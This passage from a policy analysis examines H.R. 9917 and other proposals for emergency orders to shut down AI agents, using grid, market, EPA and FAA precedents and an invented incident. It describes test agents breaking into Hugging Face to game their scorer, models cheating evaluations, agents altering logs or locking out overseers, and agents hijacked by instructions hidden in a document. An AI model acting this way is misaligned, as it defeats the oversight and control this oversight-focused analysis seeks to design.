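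The drafting is less clear about crimes. Suppose criminals hijack an honest retailer's agent and make it pay forged invoices. Neither the retailer nor the model's developer intended that, so the loss-of-control trigger probably applies. If the criminals run their own agent, it is doing what its operator wants. The Secretary could argue that the trigger applies anyway, because the developer never intended fraud and the phrase "developer or operator" requires only one of them to object. That reading would make almost any crime committed with a large model a loss of control, which seems to stretch the term too far.

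The same trigger has no minimum level of seriousness. A coding agent that deletes a file it was told to keep has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. The Secretary could then issue an order, although the proportionality requirement should keep it limited.

An official also can't act on an unreported incident, and 15 days is a long time to wait. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to notify an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Perez notes that neither law specifies what the authority should do with the report or gives it power to intervene. If Congress passed H.R. 9917, California could know about a dangerous agent two weeks before the federal official who could stop it, unless the state alerted that official.

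### One company at a time

Under the bill, the order goes to "the covered entity at issue". The Secretary could send a second order to another company, but few of the companies in a cross-platform incident would be covered. In the invoice example, the model's developer might be. The retailer would not be, since it does not sell access to AI, and neither would the bank. A cloud host that sells access to large models might earn enough from them to be covered, but the bill would not clearly let the Secretary order it to shut down an ordinary server where a customer runs an agent's program.

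The order would therefore apply mainly to the model. Perez points out that none of the bill's measures covers the servers, the processors or the power supply. The agent's program could switch to another model, perhaps an open-weight one or one from a company below the revenue threshold. Lieu seems to have had the large commercial models in mind. On CNBC in August, he said that "advanced closed-weight models" were already breaking into other companies, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

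An earlier bill, California's S.B. 1047, went further in this respect. It would have required some operators of large computing clusters, as well as developers, to be able to carry out a shutdown, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. That bill concerned the ability to stop a system, while Perez considers H.R. 9917 the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

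### Would the Hugging Face intrusion count?

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Companies deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, so treating each result as an emergency would make little sense. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, in the best-known incident of the year, were taking part in a test, so it is unclear whether the bill would have allowed an order.

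OpenAI could argue that it would not. The company was running a planned evaluation with a task, a scorer and reduced safeguards, which is structured testing in any ordinary sense. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked, so they were trying to do well in the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" but does not attach that condition to "other structured testing", so on this reading a test that goes badly wrong still counts as structured testing.

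The Secretary could argue that the test legally ended at the edge of the controlled environment. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and its production servers were not part of a simulation. The word "other" also suggests that the drafters saw red-teaming as one kind of structured testing, so the remaining kinds should resemble it. The agents' break-in would then count as concealment from a monitoring mechanism or as a loss of control, even though it killed nobody and may have caused far less than $100 million in damage.

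The Secretary's reading is better, because an exception meant to let companies test safely should not protect a test that has harmed a stranger. But a company facing a $20 million daily fine would have good reason to argue otherwise, and a court would have to settle the dispute after the emergency.

A second problem is that OpenAI had not released the agents involved. A company is covered because it sells access to a covered system, and the bill doesn't clearly state whether the Secretary can then give orders about the company's other systems. OpenAI earns far more than $500 million from its public models, so the sensible reading is that the Secretary can, but OpenAI's lawyers could use the repeated phrase "such technology" to argue otherwise.

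The California and New York laws word the testing exception better, excluding only deception that arises in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had not designed its test to find out whether agents would attack a real company, so a similar phrase in H.R. 9917 would greatly strengthen the Secretary's case.

The bill's drafters may not have thought about this. Their copy is dated 13 July, the day the intrusion ended and a week before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents. The bill looked like a response to the attack because the sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

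Even a perfectly worded bill would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI traced it too late. An order might have helped afterward by requiring OpenAI to preserve its records and letting CISA check that every version was off.

### Other bills in Congress

Other proposals would give the decision to somebody else, or to nobody.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What they could do |
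|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senator John Kennedy) | The developer | Use a kill switch that it must build into its model |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler) | No official in published accounts; a standards agency would write guidance | Help organisations find, check and cut off agents |
| Frontier Act (Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan) | The Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict a company's AI development |
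| Bill to ban superintelligence (Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Enforce a permanent ban |

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but he would leave the company in charge of it. On Wednesday 16 September he asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked the request, but this did not defeat the bill. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul objected because the requirement was open-ended and might cover search engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

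Kennedy's bill would help if a company could not stop its own models, but OpenAI did not have that problem in July. The bill also would not help a bank that needs three other companies to act.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work out how to discover and control AI agents inside the computer networks of companies and government bodies. NIST writes technical standards but does not usually enforce them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the guidance would cover how to track agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide whether that is acceptable. Gottheimer and Lawler announced the bill on 9 September. A week later, WLRN listed it among bills that had not been formally introduced, but IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported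 on 21 September that they had introduced it. The sponsors may have filed it between the two reports.

Based on these descriptions, the bill would not let an official order a stop, but it could make other people's orders more effective. A host that keeps a list of the agents on its network and who built each one can disconnect the right agent when it receives an order. H.R. 9917 depends on somebody being able to identify the account, but does little to make that possible.

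Unlike H.R. 9917, the Frontier Act would allow the government to act before harm occurs. According to WLRN, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". But suspending development would not stop an agent that a customer is already using, and an agent stealing from a few dozen businesses might not meet the "catastrophic" threshold. The bill would also create an under secretary for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies.

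*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence as a Cabinet-level body to police the industry. The department would need to be built from nothing. In the meantime, if Congress passed both H.R. 9917 and the Frontier Act, one developer could get orders from two Cabinet secretaries. H.R. 9917 would reduce the risk of conflicting instructions by requiring its Secretary to consult Commerce.

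### The British amendment on data centres

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies when national security requires it. A proposed amendment would add a specific emergency power over data centres, with requirements for drills and notice and a right to challenge the decision in the High Court. It is unclear how far the amendment got in Parliament, so it is best treated as a proposal rather than an existing power.

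The amendment is interesting mainly because it covers data centre operators, which H.R. 9917 leaves out. An operator can stop an agent's program even if the program keeps changing models. But many operators rent out space and electricity to other companies and never see what runs on the machines. They could cut power to a whole row of servers but could not pick out one customer's agent, so they might also shut down a machine holding a hospital's records. A British minister also has no practical way to close a data centre in Ireland or Virginia.

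The drills may be the best part, because H.R. 9917 requires companies to maintain the ability to stop a model but not to practise doing it. A drill would show whether the contact number works, whether night staff know they are allowed to act, and how many unrelated customers would go offline.

### Perez's proposal for infrastructure orders

Perez would combine an early trigger with a wider group of recipients. He proposes emergency legislation under which an agency could order companies to interrupt specified agent activity when this is necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. The order could go to three kinds of company:

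- compute providers, which supply the processing power
- the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools
- the services that host models

If an agent were breaking into hospital computer systems, the agency could order a host to freeze the agent's program, a gateway to refuse its requests, and a model service to stop answering it. In each order, the agency would have to describe the activity to stop, give its reasons, and limit the disruption to other customers. It would also have to specify what must happen before the agent can restart and who certifies that it has happened. The order would expire after a short period fixed by law unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Affected parties would get a prompt review.

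The expiry date makes the early trigger easier to accept. An agency that acts on imminent harm will sometimes be wrong, and a mistaken order that ends after a few days does much less damage than one that lasts until a court cancels it. Perez contrasts this time limit with a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, under which an authority could suspend an agent's registration indefinitely.

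He also wants the law to require each company that controls a place where an agent can be stopped to maintain the ability to stop it there. Before anyone deployed the agent, a common plan would have to bind every company whose cooperation is needed to stop it. These companies would also have to keep the means of checking and carrying out a stop order out of the agent's reach.

The proposal fits a cross-platform incident much better than H.R. 9917 does, but it leaves hard practical questions. Perez gives the power to "the agency charged with oversight of the system", but many systems in the United States have no such agency, and the EU divides oversight among several. He recognises that a single authority would have to maintain contact with every site, put the cuts in the right order and confirm each one, and that several authorities would also have to coordinate with each other.

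The common plan also assumes that the companies are known in advance. That is realistic for an agent that a bank builds with two regular suppliers, but much less so for an agent that finds a new tool while working or one that has stolen an account at a host nobody expected. The agency would then be ordering a company that had signed no plan to act, and the order would depend on the host's general duty to be able to stop a customer's program.

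Perez is firmer about why the law should compel these companies. He quotes a participant in the Conficker coalition who said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit".

### Objections and replies

Most of the public argument has been about H.R. 9917. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against it in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the power immediately to deal with a cyber intrusion. The delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack supports him. His objection is weaker for an agent that stays active for weeks, or one whose owner is known and refuses to act.

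Thierer also argues that a legal standard can become a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's requirements and stop there when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This can happen, but neither he nor the sponsors offer evidence about how AI companies would respond. He draws a comparison with commercial drones, which he says American rules held back while China took the market. Drone companies spent years waiting for approvals, but H.R. 9917 requires no approval before a company releases a model, so it would not cause that kind of delay.

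His argument that American law does not govern Chinese systems is stronger. The bill's definitions aren't limited to American companies, so on paper they would cover a Chinese developer that earned enough from a covered system. But the Secretary would have trouble collecting a fine from that developer, and a criminal could choose its model for that reason.

Thierer's most serious worry is that an official who can switch off a communications technology could use that power against speech or against a company the government dislikes, which he sees as a First Amendment problem. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" that its supporters abandoned partly because people feared for free speech. The loss-of-control trigger in H.R. 9917 lends this worry some support, because it is so broad that a hostile Secretary could probably find an incident at any large developer.

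But the government's existing powers can also be abused, and the Commerce Department published no reasons for its June export controls. H.R. 9917 would at least require a determination that a defined incident had happened, a report to Congress and access to an appeals court. But it would not repeal the export controls, so an official who wanted to avoid these requirements could still send a letter like the one Anthropic received.

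Two opinion pieces argue that a kill switch would itself be dangerous. One in CyberScoop says mandatory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it.

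Anyone who could forge an order might take a model away from every hospital that uses it. The bill reduces this security risk a little by leaving the company to carry out the order, so a forger would have to deceive its staff. However, the bill sets no rules for proving that an order is genuine, and it requires the department to consider the danger to critical infrastructure only when writing its rules. The scenario with the changed passwords mainly supports keeping the controls out of the agent's reach, which Perez requires but the bill does not expressly require.

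Lieu replies to critics that kill switches are ordinary. In the same Office of Rep. Ted Lieu piece, he lists factories, subways, power grids and jet skis among the machines that have them, and says that the Food and Drug Administration orders contaminated food off the shelves. The food comparison supports giving the government power to act after a product has reached the public. It is less helpful on speed and precision, because food cannot move itself to avoid a recall, as an AI agent might.

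The two sides also disagree about what happened in July. Thierer says that by most accounts a system was directed to do something and did it. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes models that "went rogue" and argues that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. Neither description is quite accurate, because OpenAI had told the agents to exploit vulnerabilities, but not those of a real company.

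In October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) made a different complaint about the kill switches that lawmakers want. They wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who decides to use a switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. This is true of the bills taken together, since one gives the switch to Homeland Security and another to the developer. H.R. 9917 on its own is clear about who decides and fairly clear about what the company must do. It is much less clear about when an order is justified, because of the testing exception and the vague idea of an unintended goal. Its sponsors could fix most of that with a few changes to the definitions.

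Lieu also claims that 86% of voters support the idea, but by his own description the poll was about requiring companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models. It does not show that voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use that ability. A voter who supports the requirement but shares Thierer's fear of letting the Secretary decide would probably prefer Kennedy's bill.

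## How to keep an order issued in minutes accountable

People who fear a government kill switch mostly fear that an official will use it wrongly. The usual protection is to make the official justify the decision to somebody before acting, but an agent can do most of its damage during that delay. The alternative is to agree on rules before an incident, let the official act at once, and review the order afterward. American regulators already work this way on the electricity grid, the stock market and air pollution.

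### Orders on the electricity grid

A fault on the high-voltage grid can spread between companies' equipment faster than the companies can negotiate. Each region therefore has a reliability coordinator, an organisation that watches the whole network and can give "operating instructions" to companies it does not own. If a power line is close to overloading, the coordinator can tell a power station to cut its output or a local distributor to disconnect some of its customers.

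*Reliability Coordination* (2017), a set of rules written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires the company to comply with the coordinator's order unless it physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. The company can't refuse because it would lose money or because it disagrees with the coordinator. If it can't comply, it must tell the coordinator as soon as it realises this.

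Coordinators can issue an order before writing out their reasons. Staff create the record as they work, in dated logs and time-stamped call recordings that an auditor can check months later. Another NERC standard requires the person who receives a spoken instruction to repeat it back, which takes a few seconds and catches misheard orders.

Two neighbouring coordinators may also disagree about whether there is an emergency. NERC's *Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators* requires the one that doubts it to carry out the other's plan anyway, subject to the same safety and legal limits. A similar rule could stop two AI regulators from delaying a cutoff while they debated whose assessment was right. Governments would be reluctant to accept such a rule across a border, although several Canadian provinces enforce NERC's standards under their own laws.

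Compliance with grid reliability standards was voluntary until Congress acted in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. *Transmission Operations Reliability Standards*, from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes the resulting law, under which the standards are mandatory and enforceable, subject to FERC's approval.

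Grid coordinators already know every company they may have to call, and those companies have trained staff in their control rooms at all hours. AI agents are harder to manage in this respect because they can move to a host that no regulator has heard of.

### Automatic halts on the stock market

US stock exchanges use fixed thresholds instead of human judgment to decide when a market fall should stop trading. According to NYSE's *MWCB FAQ*, the exchanges stop trading for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, falls 7% below the previous day's close. They stop again if it falls 13%, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

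These "circuit breakers" halted trading four times in March 2020, according to a notice from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2022). On 16 March, the market hit the trigger one second after it opened. Each time, exchange staff saw the halt coming, opened a conference call with regulators beforehand, and kept it open until everything was trading again.

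The halts covered more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 types of option. Roughly 5,000 options trades still went through after the halts began, and the markets cancelled them. So even a well-rehearsed stop with a single signal can let some activity through. A stolen payment is also much harder to cancel than a trade between two known brokers.

Choosing the threshold has been difficult. The first rule, in 1988, halted trading when an older index, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, fell by 250 points. That was 12% at the time, but share prices rose so much that by 1996 the same drop was only 4.5%. The SEC approved higher thresholds in 1997. That October a fall of about 4.5% still caused the first halt, which the industry thought unjustified. The exchanges then moved to 10%, and in May 2010 the market fell 9% without triggering a halt. The 7% threshold dates from 2012.

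The SEC found that the 2020 halts had worked as designed and done no apparent harm, but that the evidence they calmed the market was inconclusive. Some experts had warned, based on experience in China, that traders sell faster as a threshold approaches to get out before the halt. A study by the exchanges found no sign of this "magnet effect" at the 7% or 13% thresholds.

### Sixty days under the Clean Air Act

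The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally has to ask a federal court to stop pollution that presents "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment. Section 303 of the Clean Air Act (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*) lets the agency issue its own order when a lawsuit would be too slow to protect people. The EPA must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information.

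The EPA's order takes effect immediately and ends after 60 days unless the agency sues before then. Suing extends the order by 14 days, or longer if the court agrees. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company would have to go to court to end an order, which matters a lot to a small company that can't afford a lawsuit. Congress set a shorter limit for the EPA from 1977 to 1990, when an order lasted only 24 hours, or 48 if the agency sued.

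The EPA used this power in May 2021 against Limetree Bay, an oil refinery on St Croix in the US Virgin Islands. Four incidents since February had sent oil droplets and noxious gases over nearby homes, and some of the oil had got into residents' water cisterns. The head of the EPA's Caribbean division signed the EPA's *Clean Air Act Emergency Order* (2021). The agency had already delegated the power to that post, so the order didn't need a signature from Washington.

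This was very slow by the standards of an AI incident. The order came more than three months after the first release and ran to about 45 pages. Limetree had told the EPA a day earlier that it would stop voluntarily, according to a court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice, so the order mainly controlled the restart. Limetree still disputed the EPA's authority, St. Croix Source reported in *Limetree Protests EPA Shutdown, Calls Order Unlawful*. The government sued on 12 July, one day before the order would have expired.

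If an agent were emptying bank accounts, an agency would have to send one page first and write the other 44 afterwards.

### Who should act first

A preset trigger is the fastest option. A bank could automatically hold an agent's payments once the agent had paid, say, fifty new recipients in a minute, without first having to reach an official. But it is hard to choose what to measure. Stock-market trading halts can rely on the S&P 500, a widely accepted measure of a falling market that its publisher calculates in three separate data centres. No equivalent number exists for how dangerous an agent is. A limit on payments would miss an agent that copies medical records. An attacker who learned the limit could also stay just below it, whereas hardly any trader is big enough to stop the S&P 500 from falling.

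A duty officer with standing authority, like a grid coordinator, can respond to something nobody predicted and can order several companies to act together. But in the first minutes the officer would probably know less than anyone else involved. A grid coordinator has live readings from the whole region, while an AI duty officer might have only a phone call from a worried bank and whatever the model's developer chose to share. The officer could easily sign whatever the first caller asked for, or wait until the money had gone.

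Companies can see their own systems and don't need permission to act on them, so they could act first and have a reviewer check later whether they had been reasonable. But this kind of review tends to catch only the cases where a company wrongly cuts off a customer's agent, because the customer will complain the same day. If a company wrongly leaves an agent running, outsiders may never learn that anyone made a decision. OpenAI's decision in June to let its cyber test continue, for example, became public because the company reported it.

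The best arrangement is probably a combination. Automatic triggers could hold things that are easy to release, such as a payment that has not yet settled. Companies would cut off agents on their own systems and tell the duty officer immediately. The officer would then issue orders only to companies that had refused to act or did not know they were involved. By then, the officer would usually have evidence from at least one company that had given up business to stop the agent, which is more persuasive than a competitor's accusation.

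### What each safeguard costs in speed

Few safeguards have to delay the cutoff. The times below are rough estimates for an agency that has staff on duty.

| When | Safeguard | Delay before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Before an incident | Published triggers | None |
| Before an incident | Named duty officers | None; saves hours at night |
| Before an incident | Pre-agreed measures | None; saves drafting time |
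| Before an incident | Drills | None |
| At the order | Proof of who is giving it | Seconds for a digital signature, minutes for a return call |
| At the order | Second approver | Minutes if on duty, hours if not |
| At the order | Stated target and scope | A few minutes |
| At the order | Log | None if recording is automatic |
| Afterwards | Written reasons, expiry, independent review, notice to the legislature and compensation | None |

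The law should state the grounds for a stop order, such as an agent using stolen credentials or altering its own logs, so that a company and a judge can tell whether the officer had the power to issue it. But banks could keep their exact fraud limits secret, because publishing them would mostly help thieves.

Pre-agreed measures would be a short list of actions each company has confirmed it can take. A host might agree to freeze a server with its memory intact, and a developer might agree to refuse requests from one account. The officer could then pick from the list and fill in the names, and would be less likely to improvise an order that nobody knows how to carry out.

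Drills show which companies can't do what they promised. Stock exchanges require designated firms to take part in at least one circuit-breaker test a year. Many emergency plans leave out the message to resume, but these tests include it. Firms must attest that they can process both the halt and resume messages, or report which one failed and why.

Practice and publicity can help even with simple equipment. After the fatal escalator accident near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding people to use the stop button. The same escalator trapped another rider in July, and this time somebody stopped it within about two minutes, according to Perez. One case proves little, but the existing button was evidently adequate.

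### What the order itself should contain

The recipient first needs to confirm that the order is real. If the companies have already exchanged keys, checking a digital signature takes seconds. Otherwise, the recipient can call the agency on a number it already has, rather than one given in the message.

A second approver is the only safeguard in the table that could cause a serious delay, but it also protects against a corrupt or panicking officer better than most of the others. One compromise would be to let a single officer order a cutoff for an hour and require a colleague's approval to extend it. The agent would stop even if the colleague was asleep, but the order would lapse after the hour if nobody approved an extension. A criminal could then restart the agent, so the agency would still need a reliable night rota.

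The order should name the account, credential or server that the recipient must cut off, and state what may keep running. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019), which grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, is a good example. It allowed aircraft already in the air to complete their "soonest planned landing" but not to take off again. An order against a faulty agent could similarly let it finish writing its current record but start nothing new. If criminals had hijacked the agent, this grace period would give them more time to use it.

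Someone also has to look after the agent once it has stopped. In 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, relying partly on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. Firefighters putting out a fire on board shut the locomotive down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air leaked out of the brakes, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Perez points out that the regulators' response dealt with how to hold a stopped train in place. A stopped agent may leave scheduled payments, open connections and unlocked accounts, so the order should make a named company responsible for checking them.

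People who report an agent also need to hear back. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response and climbed out onto the track. A hospital that reports a dangerous agent and hears nothing might likewise disconnect its whole network, which could do more harm than the agent.

### After the cutoff

The officer could explain the order in a sentence or two when issuing it, then give full written reasons within, say, 24 hours. A deadline that short would catch an officer who had no good reason, while the people involved still remembered what they knew at the time.

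Section 303's 60 days would be far too long to keep most agents stopped. A retailer might go out of business if its ordering system were down for two months. Since a US judge can often grant a temporary order within a day, an agency could reasonably get three or four days before it had to persuade a court to extend its order. The EPA's old limit of 24 hours would probably leave too little time to gather evidence from several companies, especially if one of them was abroad.

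Someone outside the agency that gave the order should review it. That could be a judge, or a standing panel with technical staff who can read a server log without the developer's help. Anyone the order cut off should be able to ask for a review, including a customer who was never sent the order. A panel might be quicker than a court, but it would need the power to cancel an order, and its members shouldn't depend on the agency for their next appointment.

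Notifying the legislature takes little effort and does little in a single case, but it becomes more useful over time because Congress can see patterns. It might notice that one company had received most of the orders, or that the agency routinely let orders expire without going to court. After any market-wide halt, the exchanges have six months to send the SEC an analysis with recommendations. That requirement is a sensible model for a public report on each quarantine.

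Compensation is the hardest of these to design. If a host cuts off an honest retailer because the agency named the wrong account, the retailer will want compensation. Making the host pay would encourage hosts to ignore orders. Under US law the government usually isn't liable for harm from decisions that involve policy judgement, so the retailer would probably get nothing unless Congress provided for it. A public fund for direct losses seems fairest. It could make officials hesitant to issue orders, but that risk should be smaller if the money doesn't come from their own agency's budget.

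### When a halt is too broad

After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck Offshore, which runs supply ships for the rigs, sued (*Hornbeck v. Salazar*). Less than a month after the ban began, a federal judge blocked it as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The department had treated every deepwater rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed, and he wanted it to assess each rig's actual risk.

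By the same reasoning, an agency could not cut off every agent that used a model just because one of them had stolen money. But the FAA grounded every 737 MAX after two crashes, and few people now think it should have decided plane by plane. The aircraft shared a design, and officials had some evidence that it was the problem. A broad order against agents is defensible on similar grounds if they share the thing that failed, such as a stolen credential or a corrupted tool, but not if they only share a host with a dangerous agent.

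After the judge's ruling, the department withdrew its ban and issued a second one to the same effect, so the rigs stayed idle. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded the other side more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed this because the injunction had blocked only the first ban. An agency could get around an expiry date in the same way, by letting one order lapse and signing another. A quarantine law should therefore count a repeat order towards the same time limit unless the agency has new evidence.

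Perez adds that a halt can do harm long after it ends. Rigs left the Gulf, the number of deepwater permits fell by about 71% according to one article he cites, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill would surely have caused some of this, so the figures don't show how much damage the ban did. But they suggest that a company can win in court and still be worse off than if the order had been corrected quickly.

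### Lifting the order

An official who can stop an agent also needs rules for letting it run again. Otherwise the company will either restart it too early or have to ask for permission without knowing what to prove. The 737 MAX is the best example of how to set such rules, partly because the FAA grounded the aircraft while it still knew little.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Three days later the FAA grounded the type because of "some similarities between the two accidents", as the FAA (2019) told other countries' regulators. In a later Federal Register notice, the FAA (2020) described the evidence as "the possibility of a shared cause". This evidence was enough to ground the aircraft, although it fell far short of explaining the crashes.

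The FAA lifted the order 20 months later, in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed the flight-control software involved, and every grounded aircraft needed a list of corrections before it could fly. The FAA stressed that the MAX could not return to service immediately, because the agency still had to approve each US airline's new pilot training. The head of the FAA took the training and flew the aircraft himself.

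Perez notes that the order set no date for the aircraft's return and did not require the accident investigations to finish first. Boeing and the airlines had to show that they had removed the risk. The same was true of the Boeing 787, which the FAA grounded in January 2013 because of overheating batteries. It flew again that spring, before investigators had established why the batteries failed, because Boeing's changes included an enclosure meant to contain a fire whatever its cause.

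Researchers may never find out exactly why a model did something, but a company could still show that the agent no longer has the credential it misused, that every copy of it and every agent it created has stopped, and that a person must now approve the kind of action that caused the harm. The agent could come back in stages, as Anthropic's Mythos did. For example, the agent might first read records, then change them, and later make payments.

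An open-ended order is more dangerous for a small company than for Boeing, which survived the 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX. An emergency order should therefore expire within days. An agency that wants to keep an agent off for longer should need a court to approve the conditions for turning it back on and the evidence that would satisfy them.

Somebody independent has to check the fix. The EPA barred Limetree from using auditors who had worked for the refinery in the previous three years, and the auditors could not take other work from it for three years afterwards. They had to send their report to the EPA and the company at the same time, without showing the company a draft. Limetree later agreed to correct the dangers before any restart, give 90 days' notice and install gas monitors at nine sites, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaint and Reaches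 Agreement on Stipulation with Limetree Bay*. OpenAI kept far more control over METR's review of its agents than the EPA allowed Limetree over its audit.

### Evidence the agent may have altered

Each of these steps depends on evidence that a capable agent may be able to change. Perez considers this one of the main differences between agents and older machines. An aircraft's flight recorder has no goal of misleading investigators, but people have attacked safety equipment. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely.

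The best evidence comes from records that the agent could not have reached. If a retailer's agent is paying forged invoices, the bank's own ledger is better evidence than the agent's activity log, and the host's network records can show which addresses the agent contacted. An officer could ask for two such sources before signing an order that lasts longer than an hour. Companies should also copy their logs to separate storage as soon as they receive an order, before anyone tries to repair the system.

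Sometimes no trustworthy record will exist. If a company can't show what its agent is doing, the officer could order a short pause until it can. Victorian railway companies had a similar rule for when staff warned drivers of an obstruction by clipping small explosive charges to the track. A driver who heard one go off had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

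An attacker could delete a rival's logs to get the rival's agent stopped, and an agent might plant evidence against another agent. Missing or contradictory records should therefore justify only a brief, easily reversed stop, and the agency should need outside evidence to extend it.

The same suspicion should apply when the company asks to restart the agent. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut emissions during tests and pollute more on the road, so regulators learned little from a good test result. An AI model might also act differently during tests, without anyone programming it to. Perez cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported in July 2026 that every leading model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations. An independent tester should watch the agent do real work with limited permissions, instead of relying on a test the agent might recognise.

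### Officials who wait too long

The safeguards described so far mostly protect against an official who acts too readily. But an official may also hesitate for fear of blame, because a company stopped by mistake knows whom to accuse. If nobody stops an agent, the blame is spread among the developer, the host, the bank and the criminals, and the official may escape it.

Over 40 countries had already banned the 737 MAX by the time the FAA grounded it, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. The FAA had initially supported the aircraft, and President Trump announced the reversal, as Reints (2019) reported in *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*. The agency said the information linking the two crashes had only just arrived, which may well be true, but the other regulators had acted without it. The EPA has also had to coax its own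 staff to use its emergency power. In a memo with *Initiation of Administrative and Civil Action Under Section 303*, it said it hoped the guidance would "encourage greater use" of that power.

NERC, the North American grid regulator, puts a coordinator's failure to act in the same "severe" category as a company's failure to obey. An official who faces consequences for failing to act, as well as for acting wrongly, has less reason to do nothing. But penalizing inaction too broadly would push officials to stop every agent anyone complained about, so the penalty should be for ignoring clear evidence and not for a reasonable guess that turned out badly. Short orders also help, because a mistaken cutoff is much easier to defend if it lasts an hour than if it lasts two months.

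Reviewers also need to see decisions not to act. Stock exchanges review any day the market falls by more than 5%, even if nothing triggers a halt, to see whether the rules should change. An AI agency could likewise record every request for an order that it refused or left unanswered, with the time the request arrived and the name of the officer on duty.

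## A worked incident across five companies and three jurisdictions

This incident is invented, and so are its times and numbers unless a source is named. It takes place in December 2026, under the laws in force then.

A German wholesaler of machine parts runs 400 AI agents on an American developer's model. The agents' programs run on an Irish cloud host's servers. Half of the agents maintain the wholesaler's ordering software on an American code-hosting site, and the other half pay suppliers through a Singapore payment service. At 2 a.m. German time on a Wednesday, all 400 read a document in which a criminal has hidden false instructions. From then on, each agent takes one unauthorised action a minute, either paying a stranger or making a harmful change to code that the wholesaler shares with its customers. The agents use the wholesaler's passwords, so every action looks valid.

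Together the agents take 400 actions a minute. A stop after 10 minutes leaves 4,000 actions to deal with, and a stop after 90 minutes leaves 36,000. The July attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions over several days, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. The invented agents would reach that number in about 44 minutes.

### From minute 5 to day 15

At minute 5 all 400 agents are running and have taken 2,000 actions. In Singapore, where it is just after nine in the morning, the payment service's software has flagged a jump in payments to new recipients, but nobody has read the alert. The wholesaler's staff are asleep. Any of the five companies could lawfully cut the agents off from its own systems, but none knows it has a reason to. No authority has heard of the incident. Perez describes a similar problem in which an assistant drifts from its task,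 but no single step is bad enough to justify stopping it.

By minute 30, the agents have taken 12,000 actions, and all 400 are still running. An analyst at the payment service has read the alert and phoned the wholesaler's office, which is closed. She knows which account is sending the money, but she doesn't know that AI agents are using it, whose model they run on, or that the same customer's code is changing in the United States.

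She could suspend the account under the payment service's terms, but the other companies would not have to act. The 200 paying agents would keep trying to pay and failing, and the total at minute 90 would be 24,000 instead of 36,000. But the passwords are correct, and a customer whose account was wrongly frozen might sue, so she keeps phoning.

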